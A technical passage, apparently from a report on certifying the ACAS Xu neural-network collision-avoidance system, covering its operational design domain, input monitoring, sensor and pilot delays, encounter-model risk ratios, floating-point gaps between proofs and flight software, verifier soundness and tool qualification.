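The DLR group first described the operation. PyCASX gives pilots last-resort advice in European class C airspace. Both aircraft broadcast their position and speed by ADS-B, a radio system that relies on satellite navigation, and they do not coordinate their manoeuvres.

The group then listed the conditions for the OD. It adapted a six-layer model that car engineers use to describe road scenes, and took ranges from aviation standards. The OD includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and excludes adverse weather. A breakdown of the system's functions showed that only calculating advisories uses machine learning, so only this part needs an ODD.

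To derive the ODD from the OD, the DLR group sorted the entries into physical ranges, such as altitude, and conditions that influence how aircraft behave, such as flight rules. It dropped the ownship's absolute altitude and coordinates, because a conflict gives the network the same inputs wherever it happens, and kept the flight rules. The group acknowledges that some entries do not clearly belong to either category and that developers have to use subjective judgement.

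The remaining steps refine the list:

| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Convert entries into what the network receives | Relative altitude within 10,000 ft, for the vertical network | Calculation |
| Add the characteristics of the sensors | GPS error of zero | Assumption |
| Model an encounter and look for other influences | Pilot reaction time of zero | Assumption |
| Compare with an existing data set | No new entries for the vertical network | Comparison |
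| Review the finished list | Depends on the reviewers | Expert judgement |

Two aircraft approaching each other vertically, each at 5,000 feet per minute, together cover 10,000 feet in the 60 seconds that the operational design domain (ODD) allows.

The assumptions have much weaker support. The group sets GPS error to zero because GPS is accurate and only uncommon events, such as solar storms, cause large errors at these altitudes. It sets reaction time to zero to match earlier research. But in its own description of the operation, pilots first determine whether they can follow an advisory safely, which takes time. An ODD with zero reaction time therefore excludes the way the group expects pilots to use the system.

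Each row of the table gives one range, so the table cannot show how one parameter depends on another, although EASA's definition requires this. Read literally, DLR's OD includes an aeroplane at 66,000 feet with an airspeed of zero. The distribution column is also empty except for constants, because the group has not yet collected the data to fill it in. The group therefore considers the set of parameters for DA-03 only partly complete.

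MLEAP's ODD has six parameters, while DLR's table for the horizontal network has 18 (the paper's text gives 16). The extra entries can affect which advisory is best. For example, a drone that turns more slowly needs earlier alerts. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (Werner, 2025), the master's thesis behind the DLR paper, compares the advisories for an ownship that turns at the expected rate with those for one that turns at half that rate.

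A solver could check a formal version of the ODD for contradictions, as the DLR group suggests, but it could not find a missing parameter, because nothing in the ODD refers to it. Eighteen entries are better than six, but the list could still be incomplete.

### Checking inputs in flight

Objective EXP-05 requires a system that can monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution. Checking the ranges is easy because ordinary software can compare each of the five inputs with an upper and a lower limit.

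This check detects what EASA calls an outlier, a value outside the range of at least one parameter. It cannot detect a novelty, which lies within every listed range but would fall outside the ODD if another parameter were listed. For example, MLEAP's ODD does not specify the type of aircraft. A helicopter that suddenly stops in mid-air could pass every range check, although the designers may have considered only aeroplanes.

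A range check also accepts wrong values that look plausible. If a tracking error puts an intruder a mile from its true position, the distance and angle will usually still be within their limits. Even correct inputs do not guarantee a good advisory. In Bak and Tran's scenario, the ownship turns into the intruder's path, and the inputs stay within the networks' ranges for almost a minute while the networks steer the ownship into a collision.

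Distributions are harder to monitor than ranges, because a single encounter can show that a range was wrong, but it takes many to show that a distribution was. Suppose the designers expected 5% of intruders to turn during an encounter, and the true figure is 10%. An operator that accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would need about 220 encounters for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. A small fleet might take years to record that many. EASA wants applicants to use recorded data to look for this kind of drift while a system is in service, but this can only detect drift after the system has already handled the encounters that reveal it.

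The designers must also decide what happens when a check fails. In excluded conditions, the DLR framework requires operators not to use the system, or to deactivate it. This makes sense for a system that assists with a routine task. But if a collision-avoidance system switches off because an intruder is too fast, the drone loses its protection just when it may need it. The applicant has to provide a fallback, such as the original tables or the vertical logic, and show that it works in those conditions.

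EASA also asks for an indication of confidence in the output. For an ACAS Xu network, engineers could use the difference between the best and second-best scores. But a small difference is often harmless, because two advisories can be equally good. A network can also choose a bad advisory by a wide margin.

A safety net does not help outside the operational design domain. Werner reports that PyCASX's networks give the table's advisory in 94.9% of vertical cases and 97.9% of horizontal cases, and proposes a safety net to correct the rest. Even if the net made every advisory match the table, a drone that turns at half the expected rate would still get its alerts too late.

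### Surveillance and tracking

Most proofs about the networks start from an exact position and speed for the intruder. In flight, these values come from sensors and a tracking filter. An ADS-B report shows where the intruder was when it sent the report. An intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second moves 1,100 feet in the next second, which is more than twice the horizontal limit for a near mid-air collision.

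A tracker corrects for this by projecting the intruder's path forward, which works well as long as the intruder flies straight. If an intruder at that speed turns at 3 degrees per second and the tracker receives no report for five seconds, a straight projection is off by about 720 feet, and the network receives a believable but wrong state.

ADS-B also depends on the other aircraft having a working transmitter. Without one, an intruder does not appear in the data, so the network never runs for it. Jamming satellite navigation can degrade the position estimates of both aircraft at once, so their errors are hard to treat as independent.

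The simulations by Julian and colleagues account for sensor error, but Julian and Kochenderfer tried and failed to construct a proof that includes position errors. A successful proof would show that the aircraft stay apart if the error is below a certain limit, and measurements would still have to show that the error stays below that limit.

### Delays in the response

In Bak and Tran's model, the aircraft turns at the advised rate immediately. DLR's ODD requires only that the aircraft can increase its turn rate by at least one degree per second every second. An aircraft that just meets this requirement takes three seconds to reach a strong turn and ends up 4.5 degrees behind the modelled one, the same loss of heading as a delay of 1.5 seconds.

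A remote pilot adds more delay. The advisory has to travel to the ground, the pilot has to react, and the command has to travel back. The standard pilot model for TCAS allows five seconds for the first response. Consider a drone at 400 feet per second that has 20 seconds to turn away:

| Response to a strong turn | Distance moved sideways after 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| Immediate and exact | about 3,800 ft |
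| Five seconds late, then exact | about 2,200 ft |
| Five seconds late, with a gradual start to the turn | about 1,800 ft |

The delays halve the effect of the same advisory. The system also selects a network by the previous advisory, so a delay may leave it running the "strong left" network while the drone is still flying straight.

The closed-loop proofs that allow for a delay, by Jeannin and colleagues and by Julian and Kochenderfer, concern vertical systems. For the ACAS Xu networks, an applicant would have to rely on simulation and datalink measurements. Removing the pilot from the loop would shorten the delay, but the drone would then act on advisories that no one had checked.

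### Coordination and several intruders

The closed-loop studies of the networks also assume that the intruder never reacts, but many real intruders carry their own collision-avoidance system. If two aircraft meet head-on and one turns left while the other turns right, both move to the same side and may still collide.

When two aircraft both carry collision avoidance systems, the systems exchange messages that rule out conflicting manoeuvres. If the other aircraft's message rules out a left turn, a proof that "weak left" scores best no longer determines what the drone does. A verifier could repeat the check for each set of permitted advisories, which is easy with only five advisories. Proving that the two aircraft stay apart is harder, because the analysis has to model both systems and allow for lost messages.

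Coordination also depends on people. In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The two systems had issued compatible advisories, one to descend and the other to climb. The first crew followed its advisory, but the second descended on a controller's instruction.

With more than one intruder, the system has to combine advisories that the networks produced separately. According to the DLR group, PyCASX issues the strongest advisory if the advisories do not conflict, and a separate function resolves conflicts. Suppose the advisory is a strong left turn for one intruder and a strong right turn for another. Both outputs could satisfy every proven property even if neither turn is safe. The proofs do not cover this case, so the evidence has to come from testing the combination rule and simulating encounters with several aircraft.

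### Switching between the 45 networks

A proof about one of the 45 networks assumes that the surrounding software has selected the right network for the previous advisory and τ. The selection rule is simple enough to test thoroughly or prove correct, but its input is uncertain.

The designers trained networks for τ values of 20 and 40 seconds, with none in between. If the software uses the network with the nearest value, it switches networks when τ reaches 30. When the aircraft are 1,000 feet from losing vertical separation and approach each other vertically at about 33 feet per second, a 1% error in that speed can push τ to either side of 30. The system could then change networks every second even though the encounter has hardly changed.

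Switching between networks is harmless if both give the same advisory. Engineers could use a verifier to look for an input at which one advises a left turn and the other a right turn. The proofs of the ten properties treat each network separately, so they would not find such a conflict. Bak and Tran included the selection of networks, but with an exact τ. Simulations with noisy altitudes would show how often the switching causes a reversal, which a proof of the selection rule alone would not.

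### Encounter models and the risk ratio

Large-scale simulation tests all of these parts together and is the main evidence that ACAS Xu works as a system. It requires an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave when they come close to one another. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has built such models from recordings of US radar. Engineers use them as follows:

1. They extract speeds, turns and climbs from the recorded tracks, and estimate how often each combination occurs and how it changes from second to second.
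2. They draw a large number of random encounters from the model.
3. They simulate each encounter without the collision-avoidance system.
4. They simulate it again with the system, including sensor noise and delayed responses.
5. They compare the number of near mid-air collisions.

The result is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(NMAC with the system) / P(NMAC without the system)

A risk ratio of 1 means that the system makes no difference, and a ratio of 0.1 means that it removes 90% of the risk. For collision-avoidance systems on airliners, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets a limit of 0.18 when the intruder has no such system and 0.04 when both aircraft have one and respond. The limit rises to 0.32 when the intruder has a system but does not respond, presumably because coordination then restricts the ownship's choices without any benefit. For drones, the SORA risk assessment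 method sets limits of 0.66, 0.33 or 0.1, depending on the risk in the airspace. These limits are requirements, not measured results for ACAS Xu.

Here is an invented example with a million simulated encounters:

| | NMACs without the system | NMACs with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder flies straight | 18,000 | 900 |
| Intruder manoeuvres | 2,000 | 900 |
| Total | 20,000 | 1,800 |

The risk ratio is 1,800 / 20,000, or 0.09. Some of the 1,800 collisions would have happened without the system. In others, the system turned the ownship into an aircraft it would otherwise have missed. The ratio does not separate the two, so an authority may want the number of collisions the system caused.

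Julian and colleagues report no risk ratio because they compare the networks with the tables, not with an aircraft that has no collision avoidance system. Their 10 million encounters imply about 1,472 near mid-air collisions with the updated table and 1,451 with the final networks. If every encounter were weighted equally, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 21. The simulation therefore supports the claim that the networks are about as safe as the tables, but not that they are safer.

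### Why future traffic matters

In the invented example, the system removes 95% of the collisions with straight-flying intruders but only 55% of those with manoeuvring ones. Suppose manoeuvring intruders account for 6,000 of the 20,000 potential collisions in service, instead of 2,000. The system then leaves 700 collisions with straight-flying intruders and 2,700 with manoeuvring ones. The risk ratio rises to 0.17 with no change to the software.

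Running more simulations would not reveal this error, because the engineers would still be estimating the risk for the wrong traffic. With 1,800 collisions, the random error in the ratio is already only a few per cent, and simulating a hundred times as many encounters would make it ten times smaller.

Encounter models describe recorded traffic, most of which has a pilot on board. Drones may fly slowly, circle over one place for hours or operate where radar coverage is poor. If they become common, many encounters will be between two drones. Traffic also differs between regions. EASA treats using an approved system in a new operating domain as a change that calls for suitable data and a review of the ODD's boundaries. An applicant who moves ACAS Xu to another country should also check whether the encounter model still fits the traffic there.

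Proofs can reduce reliance on simulation, but only for the encounters they cover. Bak and Tran's proof over a range of speeds applies only to an ownship flying at roughly 590 to 710 knots. Few drones fly that fast, so the proof would hardly change a risk ratio for realistic traffic. A proof for slow drones and turning intruders could change it far more, but analysts would still need the encounter model to estimate how often such encounters occur.

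## Do the proofs hold for the software that flies?

A proof about a trained network does not automatically hold for the software on the aircraft. Most verifiers model the network as computing with exact real numbers, but the aircraft's computer rounds after nearly every operation. Engineers may also have altered the network to fit that computer. Researchers have found networks that violated a property when run, even though a verifier had proved that it held. For networks as small as those for ACAS Xu, engineers can address these differences, for example by running the flight software on every input it can receive. The verifier may also have bugs that lead it to produce a false proof, which would look the same as a correct one.

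### How one network can give different answers

Computers usually work with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision, the four-byte format, keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent 16,777,216, which is 2²⁴, but not 16,777,217, which the computer rounds back to 16,777,216. The result of a sum can therefore depend on its order:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

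(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

Double precision keeps 53 binary digits and gives 1 both times, but the same thing happens there with 2⁵³.

Most units in an ACAS Xu network add up 50 products and a bias. The programmer's loop specifies an order for the additions, but the compiler may rearrange them so that the processor can do several at once. It may also merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. On a graphics processor, the order can change from one run to the next.

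Engineers may also convert a network to fixed-point numbers, which are whole multiples of a fixed step. With a step of 1/256, a weight of 0.3 becomes 77/256, or about 0.3008. Sums of such numbers are the same in any order, as long as none exceeds the range of the format. But the conversion changes nearly all the 13,305 constants, so the aircraft would carry a slightly different network from the one the proof covers.

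### Proved properties that failed in running code

Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that these differences can break a proved property. They used image classifiers, not the ACAS Xu networks, and the property was local robustness to small changes in an image. The verifier was MIPVerify, which is based on mixed-integer linear programming.

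They searched for failures in three steps:

1. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove the property.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the permitted change that brings the image closest to a different classification.
3. They made tiny random changes to that image, within the permitted limits, until rounding errors tipped the running network into the wrong class.

They tried this on 32 images of handwritten digits and 32 small photographs, with five ways of computing the network's convolutional layers:

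| Method of computing | Digits: failures out of 32 | Photographs: failures out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The property failed in 82 of 320 cases. Of these failures, 32 occurred with the Winograd method, which is faster but produces larger rounding errors. Jia and Rinard looked for images on the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so these results don't give a failure rate for ordinary use.

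A similar failure in an ACAS Xu network would swap two advisories. Their scores would be almost equal, so the swap would often do little harm. But the proof would not hold for the software on the aircraft, and a certification argument that relies on "every input in this region" would have a gap.

### Networks that detect the computer they run on

Someone can also design a network so that rounding causes large changes in its output. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, added a few units to a digit-recognition network to detect how the computer adds numbers. Their hardest example adds 512 ones, then adds a very large number and subtracts it. The result is 512 if the computer works from left to right. If it starts with the large number, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. The network can behave normally in one case and misclassify almost everything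 in the other.

One of these networks had an accuracy of 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten on the same graphics processor. Changing the batch size changed only the order of the additions.

Szász and colleagues then ran ten verifier configurations on the altered networks. All ten missed the hidden behaviour in the hardest example and in a network that reacts to the precision of the arithmetic. The ten include DeepPoly, which Damour and colleagues used to compare ACAS Xu networks with the tables, and β-CROWN, which α,β-CROWN builds on.

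A manufacturer that trains its own network has no reason to plant such a trap, and a weight of nine quadrillion would be easy to spot. The result matters more because it shows a limitation of the verifiers. Several of them account for rounding in their own calculations, so they correctly bound the network's output in exact arithmetic, but they do not bound what a particular computer will produce.

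Szász and colleagues offer no verifier that solves this problem, but they describe a case in which ordinary bound calculations are reliable. If the computer always adds in the same known order, and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding rules, the verifier's bounds also hold for the running network. Avionics can come close to this case because engineers can run a small network on one processor core, with a fixed program and no graphics processor.

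### Proving a property with room to spare

For a small network, engineers can also bound the error without knowing the order. By a standard result in numerical analysis, the error in a sum is at most the number of roundings times the largest relative error of one rounding, multiplied by the total size of the terms. (The exact formula is very slightly larger.) In single precision, one rounding changes a number by at most one part in 2²⁴. Each term in a sum of 50 products and a bias goes through at most 51 roundings, so

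error ≤ 51 × 2⁻²⁴ × (sum of the terms' absolute values)

The factor in front is about three millionths, so if the absolute values add up to 1,000, the error is at most about 0.003, in whatever order the terms are added. The remaining layers can magnify these errors, so a program has to calculate how large they can be in the five scores.

The same formula would have exposed the hardest network from Szász and colleagues. With numbers as large as 2⁵³, the bound exceeds 1,000, which is wide enough to include both 512 and 0.

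An old proof can still be useful if the combined error from conversion and rounding is bounded. Suppose a verifier has proved that, for every input in property 3, some other advisory scores at least 0.5 lower than "clear of conflict". If the error moves each score by at most 0.1, the gap can shrink by at most 0.2, and the property still holds.

A proof must also limit how far the flight software's outputs can differ from those of the verified network. Jia and Rinard warn against verifying a network for input changes of up to 0.1 and then claiming robustness only up to 0.09999, because that small margin isn't guaranteed to cover the difference.

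### Running the flight software on every input

Jia and Rinard's remedy for networks with few inputs is to round the inputs to a grid. Engineers can then run the actual software on every possible rounded input, so the test covers any effect the compiler and processor have on the arithmetic.

In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, they tried this on networks of the ACAS Xu type. The tables behind the original 45 networks were not available to them for regulatory reasons, so they adapted the HorizontalCAS software to produce tables with varying speeds and trained two networks of their own. Both are for a previous advisory of "weak right" and a τ of 5 seconds. Their grid has 32 distances, 41 directions, 41 relative headings and four speeds for each aircraft:

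32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 states

They compared the time to run the networks with the time ReluVal needed for property 9, which requires "strong left" when an intruder is nearby:

| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 5 layers of 50 units | 7 layers of 100 units |
| States with the table's advisory | 96.87% | 98.54% |
| ReluVal on property 9 | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
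| Running the 60 grid points within property 9 | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Running all 860,672 grid points | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

ReluVal took 275 times as long on the larger network as on the smaller one, but running every grid point took only about twice as long. The rounding step added about 2% to the running time.

The paper gives these times without stating whether property 9 held, and in one place it names "weak right" as the required advisory. Using 60 points also leaves a small gap. Property 9 includes directions down to −0.4 radians, but an input at −0.4 rounds to the grid point at −0.471, outside the property's bounds. Running the whole grid produces the outputs for such points, but a complete check must also compare those outputs with the property.

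The tests ran in PyTorch on a desktop processor, so they do not verify any flight software, but they suggest that an applicant could do so. At the small network's speed, testing the 120 million states of the original ACAS Xu tables would take about a minute. If an aircraft's computer could run the network only 1,000 times per second, a figure chosen for illustration, the test would take about 33 hours. That is still practical if engineers repeat it only when the software changes.

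One run per input is enough only if the software always gives the same output for the same input. If the order of the additions can vary between runs, a second run could give a different score. Bak and Tran's closed-loop method also depends on running the networks, so engineers could repeat those runs with the flight software.

### EASA's objectives for the conversion

EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the concept paper's Issue 02, has four objectives for the step from the trained model to the inference model:

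- **IMP-04**: the applicant identifies every change made after training, such as conversion or optimisation, and validates its effect on the model's behaviour and performance.
- **IMP-05**: the applicant develops the inference model into software or hardware under suitable development assurance.
- **IMP-06**: the applicant verifies that none of these changes has damaged the model's defined properties.
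- **IMP-07**: the applicant assesses how the computer used for training differs from the one used to verify the inference model, and whether the differences affect the model.

For IMP-05, EASA mostly relies on existing guidance for avionics software, hardware and multicore processors. But it expects that new guidance will be necessary for graphics processors and other AI accelerators, whose timing and internal interference can be hard to predict. The ACAS Xu networks are small enough to run on ordinary processors, so an applicant can avoid that difficulty.

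Under IMP-06, EASA expects specific methods such as formal methods to be necessary, which gives proofs a stronger role than they have for robustness under LM-13. This difference makes sense because engineers must decide what the network should do in bad conditions before they can prove robustness, but they only need to compare two versions of the same network to prove that a conversion preserved a property.

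In its introduction to this step, EASA also mentions analysing the implementation, or running both models on the same test data and getting the same results. An applicant could argue for either method, but equal results on test data would not rule out the failures that Jia and Rinard found, which came from inputs chosen to lie on the edge.

For an ACAS Xu network, a useful list of properties to preserve would include its advisories over the whole operational design domain, with a stated tolerance near the boundaries between advisories. If the list contained only the ten properties, the conversion could change the advisory almost anywhere else and still pass.

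Tools for comparing two networks are improving. Ladner and colleagues report results for the new "isomorphic" ACAS Xu benchmark, which, judging by its name, compares networks that should compute the same function. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 cases in the 2026 competition, proving 46 and refuting four. PyRAT settled 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32. Verifying a converted network against the original therefore looks feasible at this size, although these tools have the rounding problem that Szász and colleagues describe.

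IMP-07 does not apply if the applicant verifies all the model's properties on the target platform, with the inference model itself. This exception suits ACAS Xu well, because running every rounded input on the aircraft's computer would verify any property of a single output. It would also provide direct evidence for IMP-06, because the applicant would be checking the properties after all the changes had been made. EASA does not mention this method, so the applicant would have to propose it.

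### Can engineers trust the verifier?

An engineer can check a counterexample by running the network on it but can't check a proof that way, so a bug that produces false proofs can go unnoticed.

Verifiers do give wrong answers. In the main part of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted these wrong results or missing counterexamples:

| Tool | Wrong result or missing counterexample |
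|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The other five tools had none. They include PyRAT and Vibecheck.

The counts include both serious and harmless errors. Agate, an unfinished tool, produced no accepted counterexamples in the detailed results, so most of its 955 errors are probably violations that it reported without valid evidence. An engineer would notice those at once. α,β-CROWN and CORA made one error each and NeuralSAT made 94, all on benchmarks other than ACAS Xu.

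The organisers can only catch a false proof if they know the right answer or if another tool finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 case in which Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a benchmark of image networks. No other tool found a counterexample to any of them, but the result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver that Marabou used.

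Zhou and colleagues built a test for such errors. They choose an input in advance and train a network to misclassify it by a small margin. They also train the network to resist the usual searches for bad inputs, so that a verifier cannot easily find the planted counterexample and has to attempt a proof. A verifier that then reports a proof has a bug. Using 26 networks and 206 planted counterexamples, they found bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

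The competition has adopted a version of this test. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every case in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so tool developers could know the right answers beforehand. In the 2026 version, several tools proved the same 14 cases, while other cases had counterexamples. α,β-CROWN made its one error here, and NeuralSAT made eight.

Another benchmark uses the construction from Katz and colleagues' proof that verification is NP-complete. Its proposer generates 50 logical formulas that have a solution and 50 that do not, and turns each into a network, so the right answer is known for all 100. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, answered every case correctly, while SuperSimple made 14 errors.

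Rounding makes even a counterexample hard to judge. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples whose inputs fell outside the property's bounds by a small tolerance. Two tools could therefore give opposite answers and both be right under the rules, if one proved the exact property and the other found a counterexample to a version with slightly wider bounds. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the bounds, and a fixed version of one program computes the output. If that output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that another implementation may give a different result in a case this close to the border.

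### Proofs that a second program can check

Tests like SoundnessBench can reveal bugs but cannot show that a verifier has none. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues consider modern verifiers too complex to verify directly. Instead, the verifier can write out its proof for a much simpler program to check.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, extended Marabou to produce proofs that a checker can verify. Their method uses Farkas' lemma, which guarantees that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply them by suitable numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1. The verifier may need a long search to find the numbers, but the checker only has to multiply and add.

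The network with one input x and output |x| can serve as an example again. The claim is that the output y stays below 1.5 for inputs between −1 and 1. The proof splits into two cases, and each assumes the opposite of the claim:

- If the first unit is active, then y = x. Adding x ≤ 1 and −y ≤ −1.5 gives x − y ≤ −0.5. Since x − y is 0, this means 0 ≤ −0.5.
- If the first unit is inactive, then y = −x. Adding −x ≤ 1 and −y ≤ −1.5 gives −x − y ≤ −0.5. Since −x − y is 0, this again means 0 ≤ −0.5.

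The checker confirms both sums and checks that the two cases cover every possibility. A proof for an ACAS Xu network can contain very many cases, but the checker treats each one the same way.

Marabou's built-in checker may have bugs too. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues therefore began a new one in Imandra, which lets engineers both write a program and prove it correct (*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2023). The new checker computes with unlimited precision, so it makes no rounding errors. This can make it slower, and it offers several modes that trade reliability against speed. In 2023 they had proved that the checker respects the relevant theorems of linear algebra but had not yet verified it as a whole. They continued this work in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024).

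In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) try to extend checkable proofs to abstraction, a faster method in which the verifier replaces the network with a simpler one. The proof then has to show both that the simpler network has the property and that the replacement was legitimate. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, but the 2026 rules did not require them. Zhou and colleagues point out that each proof-producing method is tied to a particular verifier, so it cannot be used to check other verifiers' answers.

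A checked proof is still about the network as the verifier read it. If the checker and the verifier both assume exact arithmetic, even a perfect checker does not show that the property still holds with rounding on the aircraft. The applicant also needs the margin or the exhaustive run.

### What tool qualification would require

Aviation's existing software standard, DO-178C, requires a manufacturer to qualify any software tool that replaces, reduces or automates a required activity if nobody verifies the tool's output. The companion document DO-330 defines five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

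A tool's qualification level depends on what errors it could cause or miss. A program that converts the trained network into flight code could put an error into the aircraft, so for level A software it would need TQL-1. A manufacturer would probably rather verify the converted network than qualify the converter, since IMP-06 requires that verification anyway. A verifier can only fail to detect an error, so it would need TQL-5, or TQL-4 for level A and B software if the manufacturer also uses its results to justify skipping other activities.

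To meet TQL-5, a modest standard, the manufacturer specifies what the tool must do and shows that it does so in the environment where engineers will use it. Networks with planted counterexamples would make good test cases. Under DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, the applicant must also justify that the method never reports a property as true when it may be false, which is harder. Given the results of Szász and colleagues, an authority could reasonably ask whether that justification covers the arithmetic of the aircraft's computer or only exact arithmetic.

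Qualification also applies to a particular version of a tool in a particular environment. α,β-CROWN runs on PyTorch and graphics processors and uses the commercial solver Gurobi for some problems. Changing any of these could mean repeating part of the qualification. If a qualified checker confirms every proof, the manufacturer can argue that the verifier needs no qualification because the checker has verified its output. Engineers could then use the fastest version available.

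For a network whose inputs are rounded to a grid, the tool can be simpler still, just a test program that runs the flight software on each grid point and checks that the advisory satisfies the property. The manufacturer would have to show that the program tests every grid point and that the flight software rounds its inputs to the same grid.

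## Can the same proofs be had for other learned avionics?

Engineers can get similar proofs for other avionics networks that take a few numbers as inputs and whose correct behaviour follows from those numbers. Networks that interpret camera images are much harder to verify, because they have thousands of inputs and nobody can define "runway" or "taxiway sign" in terms of pixels. Verifiers can still show that small changes to a chosen image leave the network's answer unchanged. They can also analyse a network together with a second network that imitates the camera, but then someone has to show that the imitation is good enough.

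### What makes ACAS Xu easy

The prospects for a proof depend on the number of inputs, on whether engineers can write the desired behaviour as a property, and on the size of the network. Here is how some other aviation networks compare with ACAS Xu:

| Network | Inputs | Can engineers write down the right behaviour? | Constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ACAS Xu network | 5 | Yes, from the tables | 13,305 |
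| Collision-avoidance network that Liu and colleagues examined | 8 | Partly: stay 2,000 metres apart | about 4,800 |
| Taxiing controller joined to an image generator | 4 | Yes: steer back to the centre line | 203,000 |
| Bearing-life estimator | 400 to 800 | Partly: give steady and plausible estimates | 60,000 to 262,000 |
| Runway-sign detector | 49,152 | No | not reported |

Cofer (2023), in the Collins Aerospace talk *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, suggests two places where aviation could start. The first is software at design assurance level D, where a failure has only minor effects and testing is enough, without examining the inside of the network. The second is any network with a few well-defined numerical inputs, each with a known minimum and maximum. Cofer thinks such networks could qualify at every level up to A. The applicant would have to justify that the network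 has no unintended behaviour, using formal methods, ordinary mathematics or extremely dense test data. He expects that complex networks cannot yet meet this requirement.

His chart of possible applications includes fuel measurement and choosing the best flight level, which both sound like problems with a few numerical inputs. But he notes that the simple applications don't need machine learning. Other methods exist, and a network only saves memory or computing time, as it does for ACAS Xu. Proofs are therefore easiest to get where networks are least needed, because perception, which neural networks are good at, is the hardest thing to verify.

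### The bearing-life estimator

ForMuLA, the joint study by EASA and Collins Aerospace, tried formal methods on a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. According to EASA, maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. If it is too low, they replace a good bearing, and if it is too high, a worn one may stay in service.

The network receives sensor readings from several successive moments. Twenty readings at each of 20 moments, for example, would make 400 inputs. The three published versions are all convolutional networks with ReLUs and have between 400 and 800 inputs.

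Nobody can write the main requirement as a property. A good estimate matches the time until the bearing really fails, but two bearings with identical readings can fail at different times. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, therefore formalised other requirements that a good estimator should meet, such as stability and monotonicity. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, released the networks, test data and example properties so that others could try their verifiers on them. Ladner and colleagues describe three kinds of property:

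- **Robustness**: if some readings change by a given percentage, between 5% and 40%, the estimate must stay close to its original value.
- **Monotonicity**: if readings shift consistently in one direction, by 5% to 20%, the estimate must move the right way. More wear, for example, should not lengthen the remaining life.
- **If-then**: if the readings lie in certain ranges, the estimate must lie in an expected range.

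These properties permit many bad estimates. A network that always output "1,000 hours" would pass every robustness check, as well as a monotonicity check that only forbids the estimate from rising as wear increases. The if-then properties, which most resemble the ten ACAS Xu properties, could expose it.

Ideally the estimator would be stable at every possible input. Kirov and colleagues replace this global requirement with many local ones, each covering the inputs near one point in the test data. They write these as linear constraints and give them to an existing verifier.

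Their procedure first uses abstract interpretation to bound the network's output, much as ReluVal does. If the bounds are too wide to show whether the property holds, it uses simulation to search for an actual violation. If the search finds none, the case remains unresolved.

Today's verifiers leave no such cases in the public benchmark. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) included the estimator, and so did the 2025 edition that Kaulen and colleagues describe. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 cases, with an average time limit of just under six minutes per case. They proved 45 and found counterexamples to the other 17. These violations aren't necessarily faults, because a script picks the test points at random and some of the permitted changes are very large.

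The robustness cases change only 2 to 16 of the 400 or more readings at a time and hold the others fixed, so the perfect score is less of an advance on ACAS Xu than it sounds. With 400 readings, checking every possible pair around a single test point would already take 79,800 proofs. Real disturbances may also affect all the readings from a faulty sensor, or all the sensors at once.

Engineers have to use statistics to generalize from the test points to the rest of the domain. If they draw 300 points at random from flight records and prove robustness at every one, they can be 95% confident that robustness fails at fewer than 1% of the points in such records. This applies to future flights only if they resemble the recorded ones. Kirov and colleagues leave a mathematical bound on the error of this generalization to future work. ForMuLA also used statistical methods to check the quality of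 the data, which no proof about the network can do.

### Why nobody can define a runway in pixels

For a network that detects runways, the input region of a property would have to be the set of all images that show a runway. Lower and upper bounds on individual pixels cannot define that set.

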